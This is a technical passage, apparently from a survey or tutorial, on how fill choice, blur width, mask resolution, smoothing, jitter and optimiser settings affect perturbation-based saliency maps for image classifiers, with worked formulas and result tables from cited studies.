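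The closest work is *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026), which benchmarks 13 explanation methods on ResNet-50 and seven networks from the transformer family. The methods include occlusion, LIME and RISE but no learned-mask method. The benchmark measures stability as the largest change in the map across three slightly altered copies of the image, so lower is better. Each method had one fixed configuration and one seed, so the benchmark doesn't test how the map changes with the settings.

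| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Range over all eight networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.19 to 0.44 |
| Occlusion | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.71 to 1.45 |
| LIME | 1.31 | 1.68 | 1.27 to 3.18 |

On ViT-B/16, the standard vision transformer, two of the gradient-based methods became very unstable, with sensitivity values above 16, but none of the three perturbation methods did. RISE was the most stable of the three, but its maps were also by far the most diffuse in the benchmark, and a nearly flat map can't change much. LIME was least stable on MaxViT-S, a transformer that combines local and image-wide attention. It was more than twice as unstable there as on ResNet-50, which is a good reason to measure sensitivity again on a new architecture.

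### Repeating the test on another classifier

Bansal and colleagues released their code with the list of 1,735 images and a script that runs the sweeps on five sample photographs. Like their study, the procedure below changes one setting at a time, but it adds a baseline for random noise.

1. Choose about 100 images that the classifier labels correctly. Include small and large objects and some scenes with several objects of the same class, because these are the cases in which occlusion and RISE fail. Fix the target class, the type of score (logit or probability) and the image preprocessing.

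2. Measure the noise before anything else. Run the default settings with five seeds and calculate SSIM and rank correlation for all ten pairs of maps from each image. For LIME, keep the superpixels fixed, as *GLIME* (2023) does by giving the segmentation algorithm its own constant seed, so that only the random samples differ. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* uses the average rank correlation over all pairs of runs as its measure of consistency, and calculates it on superpixel weights instead of pixels, which stops large superpixels from dominating.

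3. Decide on a range for each setting before looking at any maps. Half and double the default is a reasonable start. The range should contain only values that a careful user might pick, since an absurd value will make any setting look important.

4. Change one setting at a time and run the same five seeds again. Compare each new map with a default map from a different seed. If these pairs are as similar as the pairs in step 2, the setting has no detectable effect beyond random noise. Scale all maps in the same way, because SSIM depends on the range of values.

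5. Report the median similarity and the lowest tenth along with the mean, and look at the worst images by eye. A mean SSIM of 0.9 can come from maps that all changed slightly or from a few that changed completely.

6. For insertion, deletion or localisation scores, report the standard deviation across seeds for a single image separately from the shift in the mean over all images, and state the number of images. Without these figures, readers can't tell whether a ratio such as 74 comes from a large shift or from a large sample.

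7. Vary two settings together if one can compensate for the other. Learning rate and iterations are the obvious pair, since a run with half the learning rate may need twice as many steps to reach the same mask.

For Meaningful Perturbation, testing two alternative values for each of five settings, one setting at a time, requires 11 configurations including the default. With 100 images and five seeds, that makes 5,500 maps. At 300 iterations per map, this requires 1.65 million forward and backward passes through the classifier. A pilot with 20 images needs a fifth as many passes and is enough to find the settings with large effects.

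## Choosing the blur radius or other fill for removed pixels

A perturbation method has to replace removed pixels with other content, because no pixel value means "nothing here". The map therefore shows how the score responds to that replacement. A grey fill compares each region with a flat grey patch, a blur compares it with a coarser version of itself, and a generative model compares it with other content that could plausibly have been there.

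### What each fill removes and adds

Filling a region with a constant colour removes all detail inside it but leaves its outline, so a mask that follows the edge of a bird produces a bird-shaped silhouette. The fill also adds sharp edges, which a network's filters treat like any other edges. The term "zero fill" is ambiguous because most ImageNet classifiers first subtract the average colour of the training images. Setting pixels to zero after this step makes them mid-grey, while setting them to zero before it makes them black.

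Blur removes fine detail but preserves the arrangement of large shapes and colours. Noise also removes detail, but it adds fine, high-contrast texture. Fong and Vedaldi warn that constant and noise fills produce artefacts more easily than blur, because they can create sharp colour contrasts. *IBO* (2024), a study of tissue images, describes a noise fill that draws each replacement pixel from the image's own histogram, which preserves the overall mix of brightness values but not their arrangement.

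*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, by Agarwal and Nguyen, compares the fills on 1,000 photographs of birds. A segmentation network outlined each bird, and each fill replaced everything inside the outline. The classifier Inception-v3 labelled 92.3% of the original photographs correctly, 26.4% after blurring, 13.3% with grey, 8.9% with generated content and 4.4% with noise. Chance would be 0.1%, so some evidence survived every fill, probably in the background and the outline. Accuracy also falls when a fill pushes the classifier towards an unrelated class, so the low figure for noise doesn't prove that noise removes the most evidence.

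### How much a blur of a given width erases

A Gaussian blur of width $s$ (its standard deviation, which many papers call the radius) reduces the contrast of a striped pattern without moving the stripes. If the stripes repeat every $p$ pixels, the blur multiplies their contrast by

$$e^{-2\pi^2 s^2/p^2}$$

| Period of the pattern | $s$ = 5 | $s$ = 10 | $s$ = 20 | $s$ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 29% | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
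| 40 pixels | 73% | 29% | 0.7% | 0% |
| 80 pixels | 93% | 73% | 29% | 6% |
| 160 pixels | 98% | 93% | 73% | 50% |

Any image is a sum of sine-wave patterns. Fur and feathers consist mostly of patterns with short periods, while bodies and backgrounds consist mostly of patterns with long ones. A dark object on a light background spans about half a period, so an 80-pixel animal corresponds to a period of about 160 pixels. The default blur width of 10 pixels therefore removes the texture of fur but leaves about 93% of the contrast between the animal and its surroundings.

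A blurred image often retains enough information for a classifier to recognize it. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 whole images at a width of 10, the average probability of the correct class was still 0.32. If an image's score stays high even when the whole image is blurred, the deletion game may have no mask that lowers it sharply.

The deletion game also needs larger masks when the blur is weak. Suppose a classifier relies on 40-pixel patterns spread evenly over an object and stops predicting the label once half of their total contrast is gone. With $s = 30$, the mask has to cover half the object. With $s = 10$, each covered part keeps 29% of its contrast, so the mask has to cover 71%. With $s = 5$, blurring the entire object removes only 27% of the contrast, so the mask also has to cover other evidence in the background.

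In the preservation game, by contrast, a wider blur requires a larger mask. If the classifier needs 80% of the contrast, the mask must keep 80% of the object when $s = 30$ but only 25% when $s = 5$, because at $s = 5$ the blurred part of the object still supplies the remaining contrast. Real classifiers don't simply add up contrast, though, and in the sweep by Bansal and colleagues a wider blur gave more compact masks only on the robust ResNet-50.

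No single blur width suits objects of all sizes. To reduce a pattern to about a tenth of its contrast, $s$ must be about a third of the pattern's period, or two-thirds of the object's width. A bird's head 15 pixels wide needs a blur width of 10, but a dog 100 pixels wide needs 67. On a 224-pixel image, a blur of width 67 leaves little more than gradual changes in colour. Kept regions then have sharp edges against the blurred background, as they do against grey, so blur loses its main advantage over a constant fill.

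The blur is also narrower than its stated width if the kernel (the grid of averaging weights) is too small. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) used a width of 10 with a kernel 21 pixels across. This kernel ends one standard deviation from its centre, which reduces the effective width to about 5.6, so a 40-pixel pattern keeps 66% of its contrast instead of 29%. A kernel about six times as wide as $s$, here 61 pixels, avoids the problem.

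### Two operators that share the name "blur"

Meaningful Perturbation's variable-width blur and the blend with one fixed blurred copy, which Agarwal and Nguyen use, differ only at mask values between 0 and 1. With a full width of 10 and a mask value of 0.5, they leave this much contrast:

| Period of the pattern | Variable width | Blend with a fixed copy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pixels | 0.7% | 50% |
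| 20 pixels | 29% | 50% |
| 40 pixels | 73% | 65% |
| 80 pixels | 93% | 87% |

At a mask value of 0.5, variable blur removes the finest detail but barely changes the large shapes, while the blend keeps at least half the strength of both. If a classifier relies on texture, variable blur can destroy its score with mask values around 0.5, while the blend needs values closer to 0. The same mask value can therefore represent different amounts of removal in maps made with the two methods.

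The operators also give the optimiser different gradients. When the mask value $m$ is near 1, variable blur reduces contrast in proportion to the square of $1-m$. Lowering the mask from 1 to 0.9 reduces the contrast of a 40-pixel pattern by 1%, compared with 7% for the blend. At exactly 1, the gradient of variable blur is zero, so it gives no direction to a search that starts from the untouched image. Code that approximates variable blur by interpolating between a few pre-blurred copies avoids the zero gradient.

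### The same mask with two fills

In July 2026, Trędowicz and colleagues published a direct test of how much a preservation mask depends on its fill. Their method, SEAMS, produced masks for ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer, that kept less than 2% of the image on average. They scored each mask twice, once with the removed pixels filled with grey and once with them filled from a blurred copy of the image (blur width 20), which is close to the fill used during optimisation.

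| Images | Class probability with grey | Class probability with blur |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of ten images | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| Spaniel | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Coucal (a bird) | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| Carousel | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The sample is small, and the spaniel and the coucal account for about half of the total gap, but the results still show that a region can be "sufficient" with one fill and clearly insufficient with another. Trędowicz and colleagues acknowledge this and call their regions sufficient only together with the fill. They attribute the lower scores to the loss of coarse context that the blur had supplied. The grey fill may also lower the score directly, even for a region that contains all the evidence the classifier needs. Scoring a fully blurred image would show how much of the 0.93 comes from the mask.

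Another of their tests, on 100 images, shows why a random mask is a useful control. They kept 10% of the pixels and filled in the rest with ROAD's interpolation. ViT-S/16's average class probability was 0.59 with the pixels that SEAMS ranked highest, 0.52 with random pixels, and 0.14 with a box in the centre of the image. Random pixels do well because interpolation can rebuild much of a picture from an evenly scattered sample. With this fill, a high class probability from 10% of the pixels is therefore weak evidence that those pixels are the important ones.

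### How convolutional networks and transformers react to missing regions

Jain and colleagues use the term missingness bias for the effect that the fill itself has on the classifier's output. When they blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels in 10,000 ImageNet images, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, whatever the image showed. Once a quarter of the image was black, most predictions had little to do with its content. The predictions also changed quickly when they blacked out the least salient patches first, so the loss of evidence can't be the main cause of the changes.

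A convolutional network slides its filters over the whole pixel grid and can't skip removed pixels, so it processes a black square as a dark object with four sharp edges. A vision transformer first turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that includes the patch's position, and its later layers accept any number of tokens. The user can therefore delete a removed region's tokens instead of painting over the region. With deleted tokens, ViT-S usually kept its prediction or switched to a related class. Blacking out pixels affected ViT-S more than deleting tokens did, but much less than it affected ResNet-50. For this reason, *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) recommends transformers for feature attribution.

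The bias carries over into the maps. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours and compared the top-ranked patches. The overlap between colours was barely higher than between random explanations. They also learned masks on a 14 by 14 grid with a black fill, in the style of Meaningful Perturbation. Removing the top-ranked patches changed ResNet-50's predictions no faster than removing random ones. However, this test also blacks out patches, so even a good map could score poorly on it. Blurring reduced the bias without eliminating it, though the short kernel made that blur much weaker than its stated width implies.

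Deleting tokens works for occlusion and LIME, which hide whole regions, but not for learned masks, because optimising them requires intermediate values and a token can only be present or absent.

Painting over regions can also change a transformer's predictions. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a transformer that correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan but predicted "healthy" after irrelevant patches were blacked out, with the tumour still visible. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025) gives examples in which deleting, blurring or averaging random pixels changed the predictions of both a ResNet and a vision transformer while most of the content was still visible.

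One remedy is to retrain the classifier on images with half of their patches missing. This worked for ResNet-50, but the resulting map explains the retrained network, not the original. Sridhar and colleagues instead correct the original network's outputs. They multiply the logits by a matrix and add a constant to each, choosing both so that the output for a blacked-out image matches the output for the intact one. They do this even for images that have lost the decisive evidence, so the correction could hide some of the drops that a saliency map is meant to record. For 1,000 classes, the correction has about a million parameters, and Sridhar and colleagues warn of overfitting with this many classes.

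### The case for generated content, and the reply

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, argue that an explanation shouldn't depend on inputs unlike anything the classifier was trained on, because its behaviour there is ill-defined. For a removed region, they want the average class probability over everything that could plausibly fill the gap:

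$$p(c \mid x_{\text{kept}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x} \sim p(\hat{x} \mid x_{\text{kept}})}\big[\,p(c \mid x_{\text{kept}}, \hat{x})\,\big]$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the content that replaces the removed pixels, and it is sampled from a generative model that fills holes in photographs. The model's input must specify exactly which pixels are missing, so FIDO learns a probability of keeping each pixel and draws binary masks from these probabilities.

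Chang and colleagues compared fills on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The generated fill had a localisation error of 57.0%, against 51.6% for blur and 46.7% for a simple average of nearby pixels. Its maps were compact, and a compact map can't fill the large box that a person draws around a whole object. The generated fill did much better on the saliency metric, scoring −0.02 against 0.77 for blur, where lower is better. This metric crops the image to the salient region, enlarges the crop and gives a better score to a small box that the classifier still recognises.

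Agarwal and Nguyen added the same type of generator to three methods and tested them on 2,000 images that ResNet-50 had labelled correctly. One of the methods, MP2, is their simplified version of Meaningful Perturbation. It gradually blurs the image until the class probability reaches chance.

| Method | Localisation error, usual fill | Localisation error, generated fill | Deletion score, usual fill | Deletion score, generated fill |
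|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 41.90% | 38.95% | 0.200 | 0.177 |
| LIME | 28.05% | 26.55% | 0.136 | 0.117 |
| MP2 | 24.40% | 24.03% | 0.153 | 0.131 |

Lower values are better throughout. The deletion scores support generated content more strongly than the localisation results do, because the deletion evaluation replaces pixels with a constant. That should favour the grey fills of occlusion and LIME, yet the generated fill still did better. Generated content improves MP2's localisation by about seven images. Most of MP2's advantage over the original Meaningful Perturbation, which had a localisation error of 29.35%, comes from the redesign rather than the generator.

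Agarwal and Nguyen also investigated why grey does worse. A 53-pixel grey square placed entirely outside the object's box changed the class probability by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.04 for generated content. In LIME, about a fifth of the greyed-out images received one of just three labels: jigsaw puzzle, maze or hen-of-the-woods (a mushroom).

However, filling removed pixels with a generator introduces new settings and biases. One such setting is the threshold that turns a soft mask into a binary one. When Chang and colleagues added their generator to Meaningful Perturbation, localisation error was 57.5% at a threshold of 0.4 and 90.2% at 0.1, compared with 61.3% for plain blur.

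The generator also affects the choice between deletion and preservation. Chang and colleagues chose preservation because their deletion maps had more artefacts, especially with a mean-colour fill. Agarwal and Nguyen chose deletion because the generator had learned to fill holes from their surroundings. When they gave it only a bird and used it to fill in the background, it produced feathers and beaks.

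Newer generators have similar limits. Cohen and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, to evaluate finished maps. They had to write a prompt for each image and leave out classes that the model draws badly. They worked in patches of 16 pixels because the model fills in scattered single pixels poorly. They never replaced more than half of the image, because beyond that the model often just added another object.

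Even with a perfect generator, a saliency map could be misread. In an example from Agarwal and Nguyen, a grey square over part of a freight car lowered the class probability from 0.83 to 0.39, while their generator completed the car. If the surroundings predict a region's content, the generator restores the evidence, the score hardly changes and the map marks the region as unimportant, even if the classifier relies on it heavily. Generated content therefore measures what a region adds to the rest of the image, while grey or blur comes closer to measuring whether the classifier uses the region at all. Grey and blur also take almost no time to compute, whereas a generator that takes 0.2 seconds per fill would add about 15 minutes to an occlusion map with 4,356 positions.

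### Checking a fill before using it

Two quick measurements show whether a fill suits a given classifier and image. The first is the target score after filling the whole image. If it stays well above chance, the fill leaves usable evidence, and a deletion mask will be too large or fail altogether. The second is the target score after filling a background patch about as large as the expected mask. If it drops sharply, either the classifier relies on that background or the fill itself disrupts the output. Trying several background patches and a second fill helps distinguish these causes.

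For a learned mask on a convolutional network, blur is a reasonable first choice. A good starting width is about two-thirds the size of the parts that matter, measured in pixels of the classifier's input. If the score for the fully blurred image is still high, a wider blur will lower it but may make the mask's boundary more conspicuous. The finished mask should then be scored again with a different fill. *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022) reports that even the choice between grey and pixels from other training images can matter on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet.

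The fill should also not resemble one of the classes. Grey can look like asphalt in an aerial photograph, and black can look like empty background in a medical scan. If a classifier sorts photographs into sharp and out of focus, blurring a region adds evidence for the out-of-focus class.

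## Setting mask resolution, upsampling, smoothing and jitter

A blur fill makes sharp false edges less likely, but an optimiser can still find mask patterns that confuse the classifier. Meaningful Perturbation's safeguards against such patterns, including the coarse mask and jitter, also determine the smallest detail the map can show.

### Why an unconstrained mask finds patterns instead of evidence

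A mask that sets every pixel of a 224 by 224 image separately has 50,176 free values. Changing one of them slightly raises or lowers the score by a tiny amount. The optimiser can select the pixels whose removal lowers the score, and thousands of tiny drops add up to a large one, so the mask can disrupt the classifier without covering the object. The adversarial pixel changes used to train robust classifiers work the same way.

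A coarse mask makes this harder because all the pixels under one cell must change together. Suppose a cell covers $n$ pixels, and removing each one moves the score up or down at random by about $g$. If each pixel has its own mask value, the optimizer can set that value according to the pixel's effect, so the combined effect grows with $ng$. If the pixels share one value, their effects partly cancel and typically sum to about $\sqrt{n}\,g$. With 64 pixels per cell, this weakens the random pattern's effect by a factor of 8. If removing any part of the cell lowers the score, as it should where the cell covers real evidence, the effects add up and the coarse mask doesn't weaken them.

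Fong and Vedaldi published two masks with artefacts, one with swirls on a cup's rim and the other with sharp marks in the sky beside a pole. We can't tell from them which safeguard matters most, because several settings differed from the defaults at once. Both masks minimised the top five classes instead of one. The cup mask also combined constant, noise and blur fills, raised the learning rate from 0.1 to 1 and made both penalty weights ten times smaller. The sky mask used a constant fill but kept the default learning rate and penalty weights, so total variation at its default weight was not enough to prevent artefacts in that case. The captions give no mask size or jitter for either image.

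### What each safeguard does at its default setting

Each cell of the default mask covers 8 by 8 pixels, so the finest pattern the mask can hold alternates between neighbouring cells and repeats every 16 pixels. Bilinear interpolation enlarges the mask by giving each pixel a weighted average of the nearest cells' values. Copying each cell's value to all 64 of its pixels would create blocks with sharp edges.

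A Gaussian of width 5 then smooths the enlarged mask. The paper's formula divides pixel positions by 8 before applying the Gaussian, so taken literally, the width is 5 cells, or 40 pixels. In the paper's text, however, the blur comes after the enlargement, which makes the width 5 pixels. The figures below use 5 pixels.

Jitter shifts the image by 0 to 3 pixels while the mask stays in place. To a first approximation, this has the same effect as averaging the mask over four positions in each direction. The averaging multiplies the contrast of a pattern with period $p$ by

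$$\left|\frac{\sin(4\pi/p)}{4\sin(\pi/p)}\right|$$

| Period of the mask pattern | Can a 28 × 28 mask contain it? | Contrast left by jitter alone | Contrast left by smoothing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels | No | 0% | 0% |
| 8 pixels | No | 65% | 0% |
| 16 pixels | Yes | 91% | 15% |
| 32 pixels | Yes | 98% | 62% |
| 64 pixels | Yes | 99% | 89% |

At the defaults, the coarse grid and the smoothing account for nearly all the removal of fine patterns. Jitter matters more for a full-resolution mask with little smoothing. It may also help by moving the image relative to the fixed positions at which a convolutional network applies its filters, an effect this calculation leaves out.

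Total variation, unlike the other safeguards, only penalizes differences between cells, so a jagged pattern can survive if it lowers the score by more than the penalty it adds. Smoothing sets a hard limit on how fast the mask can change, about 0.08 per pixel at a width of 5.

### The smallest detail a mask can show

Interpolation and smoothing spread each cell over its surroundings, which weakens small marks. If the optimiser sets a square block of cells to 0 and leaves the rest at 1, the enlarged mask looks like this:

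| Cells set to 0 | Strongest removal, at the centre | Width at half that strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 28% | 14 pixels |
| 2 × 2 | 73% | 18 pixels |
| 3 × 3 | 94% | 24 pixels |
| 4 × 4 | 99% | 32 pixels |

The default mask therefore can't fully remove anything much smaller than 24 pixels across without also removing its surroundings. At the border of a large removed region, removal rises from 10% to 90% over about 14 pixels, so the outline in the map is a poor guide to exactly where the evidence ends.

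These limits help explain why small objects can be missing from the map. If a bird is 10 pixels wide, a single cell over it lowers the mask to 0.72. With the default fill, this gives a blur of width 2.8, which leaves about 68% of the contrast in a pattern the size of the bird. To remove the bird almost completely, the optimiser has to blur a 24-pixel square with nearly six times the bird's area, and the size penalty applies to the whole square. Fong and Vedaldi noticed that their method failed to produce salient maps for very small objects and attributed this to the size and total variation penalties. The coarse grid also contributes, because it makes the mask larger than the object.

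Smoothing can also merge neighbouring parts. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes this for CUB, a dataset that marks 15 parts on each bird, six of them on the head. Each feature extracted from the network covered about seven parts on average, partly because smoothed heatmaps drifted between the closely spaced parts of the head.

Shrinking the cell size and the smoothing width together shrinks every width in the table. A reasonable starting point is a cell about a third as wide as the smallest part that matters. For parts 12 pixels wide, that means 4-pixel cells, or a 56 by 56 mask, with a smoothing width of 2.5. The finer mask has four times as many cells, so the penalty weights need adjusting, and it can represent more adversarial patterns.

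### Smoothing that keeps the peaks

In extremal perturbations, Fong and colleagues wanted masks that were smooth but still close to binary. Ordinary smoothing works against this because it lowers peaks. It computes each value of the final mask $m$ as a weighted average of a rougher mask $\bar m$, with weights from a kernel $k$ that add up to $Z$:

$$m(u) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_v k(u-v)\,\bar m(v)$$

Max-convolution takes the largest product instead of the average:

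$$m(u) = \max_v \; k(u-v)\,\bar m(v)$$

Suppose the mask is a single row of cells and the kernel is 1 at the centre, 0.6 one step away and 0.2 two steps away. Ordinary convolution, with the kernel scaled to sum to 1, turns a lone 1 among zeros into 0.08, 0.23, 0.38, 0.23, 0.08. Max-convolution turns it into 0.2, 0.6, 1, 0.6, 0.2. The peak stays at 1, and the mask still can't change faster than the kernel does, because the pointwise maximum of several curves is never steeper than the steepest of them.

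However, at each pixel only the cell with the largest product receives a gradient, which slows the search. Fong and colleagues therefore replace the maximum with a weighted average that favours large values, controlled by a temperature $T$:

$$\operatorname{smax}_T f = \frac{\sum_v f(v)\,e^{f(v)/T}}{\sum_v e^{f(v)/T}}$$

At a temperature near zero, this equals the maximum. At a very high temperature it is a plain average, which is ordinary convolution apart from a constant factor. In the example, the peak is 0.2 at a very high temperature, 0.65 at $T = 0.5$, and almost exactly 1 at $T = 0.05$, the value Fong and colleagues use.

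Max-convolution keeps small marks strong, but one active cell still produces a mark as wide as the kernel, so a wide kernel covers more than a small object. A user still has to choose the cell spacing, kernel width and temperature, although Fong and colleagues say that their method removes all tunable settings from the optimisation. Their paper also omits the minus sign that the kernel's profile needs to decay. The corrected profile is $\exp(-\max\{0, z-1\}^2/4)$, where $z$ is the distance from the centre.

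A mask can also have less detail than its number of free values would allow. Singh and Namboodiri (2024), in *Saliency As A Schedule*, optimise an array with one value per pixel, then smooth it with a Gaussian and apply a soft version of max-pooling to restore the contrast lost in smoothing. The widths of both operations limit the detail in the final mask.

### Tests of mask size and safeguards

*Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* (Qi, Khorram and Li, 2019) provides the most direct evidence. Its method, I-GOS, uses the deletion game but replaces the usual gradient with the average gradient over about 20 points on a path from the fully removed image to the current mask, adding different random noise to the image at each point. Gradients that change direction from point to point largely cancel, so the average mostly reflects the consistent ones.

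Qi and colleagues left out one safeguard at a time on VGG19, a convolutional network, using 5,000 ImageNet images:

| I-GOS version | Deletion, 224 × 224 mask | Insertion, 224 × 224 mask | Deletion, 28 × 28 mask | Insertion, 28 × 28 mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.034 | 0.525 | 0.090 | 0.570 |
| No total variation | 0.031 | 0.371 | 0.084 | 0.518 |
| No noise | 0.056 | 0.419 | 0.087 | 0.563 |

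Without total variation, deletion improved slightly while insertion fell sharply, which is typical of adversarial masks. Removing the pixels that such a mask highlights sharply lowers the score, but showing only those pixels doesn't restore it. Insertion fell three times as much for the full-resolution mask as for the coarse one. Noise made a large difference at full resolution but almost none at 28 by 28, where the coarse grid already blocked most of the patterns that noise suppresses.

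In an example from Qi and colleagues, a photograph of a daddy longlegs, the full-resolution mask followed the whole legs with noise. Without noise, the mask did worse on insertion, perhaps because breaking each leg in one place was enough to lower the score. A coarse mask can't trace legs this thin, so they sometimes used 224 by 224 masks for thin parts, although they found 28 by 28 masks more pleasing to look at.

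They also ran Meaningful Perturbation and I-GOS at five mask sizes on ResNet-50:

| Mask size | Meaningful Perturbation, deletion | Meaningful Perturbation, insertion | I-GOS, deletion | I-GOS, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 | 0.047 | 0.496 | 0.042 | 0.585 |
| 112 × 112 | 0.075 | 0.509 | 0.070 | 0.594 |
| 28 × 28 | 0.115 | 0.556 | 0.106 | 0.599 |
| 14 × 14 | 0.156 | 0.596 | 0.139 | 0.639 |
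| 7 × 7 | 0.226 | 0.600 | 0.161 | 0.663 |

Finer masks appear to score better on deletion and coarser ones on insertion, but the table doesn't show which size is best, because Qi and colleagues scored each mask at its own resolution. The evaluation of a coarse mask therefore inserts larger blocks, which contain more context. They also kept the penalty weights fixed only within each resolution. Results for excitation backprop, which doesn't learn a mask, suggest how much the scoring resolution matters. On VGG19, its insertion score rose by 0.07 from 224 by 224 to 14 by 14, about half of the 0.15 rise for Meaningful Perturbation. Speed is also a weak reason to choose a coarse mask, since Meaningful Perturbation took 17 seconds per image at the finest resolution and 14 at the coarsest.

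A successor, iGOS++, optimises deletion and preservation together. This makes adversarial masks less likely, because a pattern that merely disrupts the classifier is unlikely to preserve the score when it is all that remains. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* reports that I-GOS and iGOS++ improved performance at all resolutions. Another method obtains pixel-level masks by discarding any gradient that would activate a unit of the network that the original image leaves inactive. The mask can then weaken existing evidence but can't easily create new features.

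### Coarser masks and stronger augmentation

Plummer, Vasileva and colleagues (2019), in *Why do These Match?*, later adapted Meaningful Perturbation to models that score how similar two images are. They learned an even coarser mask, 14 by 14, for both fashion products and animals, without explaining why they chose that size. On a 224-pixel image, each cell would span 16 pixels. If the smoothing were scaled in proportion, the smallest area the mask could almost fully remove would be about 48 pixels wide. That may be fine enough for a product that fills the frame, but it is too coarse for a button or an eye.

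SEAMS, the 2026 preservation method of Trędowicz and colleagues, takes the opposite approach. Its mask has a separate value for every pixel and no total variation penalty. Instead, strong random changes to the masked image make it hard for the mask to rely on fine patterns:

- The method rotates the image by up to 25 degrees and takes a crop whose side is between half and all of the original. It enlarges the crop back to 224 pixels.
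- It shifts the image by up to 0.15 in normalised coordinates. If these run from −1 to 1, as is common, that is about 17 pixels, compared with 3 for the original jitter.
- It mirrors the image half the time, blurs it half the time with a width of up to 1.5 pixels, and varies brightness, contrast and saturation.

These changes don't replace jitter exactly. The jitter in Meaningful Perturbation moves the image under the mask, which misaligns them. SEAMS combines the image with the mask before transforming the result, so they stay aligned. This rules out mask patterns that work only at one position, size or angle, but still allows patterns that follow the object's edges.

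Because SEAMS maps can look like the output of an edge detector, Trędowicz and colleagues repeated the procedure on 100 images after randomising all the network's weights. The new masks had a correlation of only 0.28 with the originals, so SEAMS doesn't simply trace edges. But the test can't rule out adversarial patterns, because these also depend on the weights.

How SEAMS compares with methods that produce smoother masks depends on the evaluation. On ViT-B/16, Trędowicz and colleagues kept the 10% of pixels that each method ranked highest and filled in the rest with ROAD's interpolation. The average class probability was 74% for SEAMS, 43% for iGOS++ and 24% for extremal perturbations, but interpolation favours scattered pixels, as the good result for random pixels showed. When they removed the most salient pixels first, iGOS++ did better, with an area under the curve of 27 compared with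 40 for SEAMS (lower is better). The methods also differ in their objectives, fills and optimisers, so neither result isolates the effect of mask resolution.

None of these studies ran a controlled sweep of the settings. Fong and Vedaldi introduced the coarse mask, total variation and jitter without testing each one separately. Qi and colleagues tested total variation and noise, but not jitter or the upsampling kernel, and in their comparison of mask sizes the scoring changed along with the mask size. Trędowicz and colleagues didn't vary the mask size or the strength of the augmentation. A controlled test would enlarge every mask to the same size before scoring, remove the same number of pixels at each step, and retune the penalties for each resolution.

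### Signs of a bad choice

Speckle (isolated dots scattered over the map) suggests that the mask has too much freedom. One test is to blur the finished mask further, make it binary and apply it again. If the class score recovers once the speckle is gone, the mask's effect probably depended on fine patterns. When Fong and Vedaldi ran this test on 5,000 images with constant, noise and blur fills, the score fell quickly with all three.

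A second test is to reveal only the highlighted pixels and check the class score. Qi and colleagues show a failure in which the score stayed low until almost the whole image had been restored. They found that mask optimisation usually works poorly when the classifier gives the class a probability below 0.01 or makes a wrong prediction, so changing the smoothing width may not help on such images. Speckle can also mean that the run was too short. SEAMS masks were visibly noisier after 500 steps than after 2,000, even though the shorter version took the median of three runs.

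Grid patterns are lines or dots spaced one or two mask cells apart. They usually come from blocky upsampling or too little smoothing. One way to check is to shift the image by half a cell (4 pixels at the defaults) and run the method again. Marks caused by the grid should stay in place, while marks that reflect evidence should move with the image. Plummer and colleagues explain that the random cropping in RISE prevents such a grid. On a vision transformer, lines 16 pixels apart may instead come from the classifier's patches.

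A blob wider than the object suggests that the cells or the kernel are too large. To check, one can halve both, adjust the penalty weights for the larger number of cells, and rerun the method. If the blob shrinks, its width came from the settings. If it stays the same and the mask passes the tests for speckle, the classifier may be using the object's surroundings.

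## Setting the learning rate, number of iterations and starting mask

A mask's resolution and smoothing limit what it can look like. Within those limits, the final mask depends on the starting mask, the size of each update and the number of updates.

### How far a mask value can move

The learning rate and the number of iterations can't be judged separately, because their product limits how far a mask value can travel. Adam, the optimiser in Meaningful Perturbation, changes each mask value $m$ by

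$$\Delta m = -\gamma\,\frac{\operatorname{avg}(g)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{avg}(g^2)}}$$

where $\gamma$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that value. With Adam's usual settings, the average on top covers roughly the last 10 steps and the one below roughly the last 1,000. If the gradient never changes, the fraction is 1 or −1 and the value moves by $\gamma$ at every step. If the gradient keeps changing sign, the top average shrinks and the bottom one doesn't, so the value moves more slowly. For a gradient of constant size, going from 1 to 0 takes about this many steps:

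| How often the gradient favours removal | Learning rate 0.1 | Learning rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 10 | 100 |
| 75% of steps | 20 | 200 |
| 60% of steps | 50 | 500 |

The default of 300 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 is enough for all three rows. At a rate of 0.01, cells in the last row would get little more than halfway in the same number of steps.

Hasany, Mériaudeau and Petitjean (2024), in *MiSuRe Is All You Need to Explain Your Image Segmentation*, published a test in which this matters. Their method explains networks that outline objects, not classifiers. It starts from a mask that keeps the object and as much of its surroundings as the network needs, then prunes the mask for 100 steps with AdamW, a variant of Adam. After each step, it sets mask values below 0.2 to zero. On 181 COCO samples, the area the mask kept, as a multiple of the object's area, was:

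| Size penalty weight | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.01 | Learning rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3.48 | 2.75 | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 3.48 | 2.57 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 3.48 | 1.07 | 0.06 |

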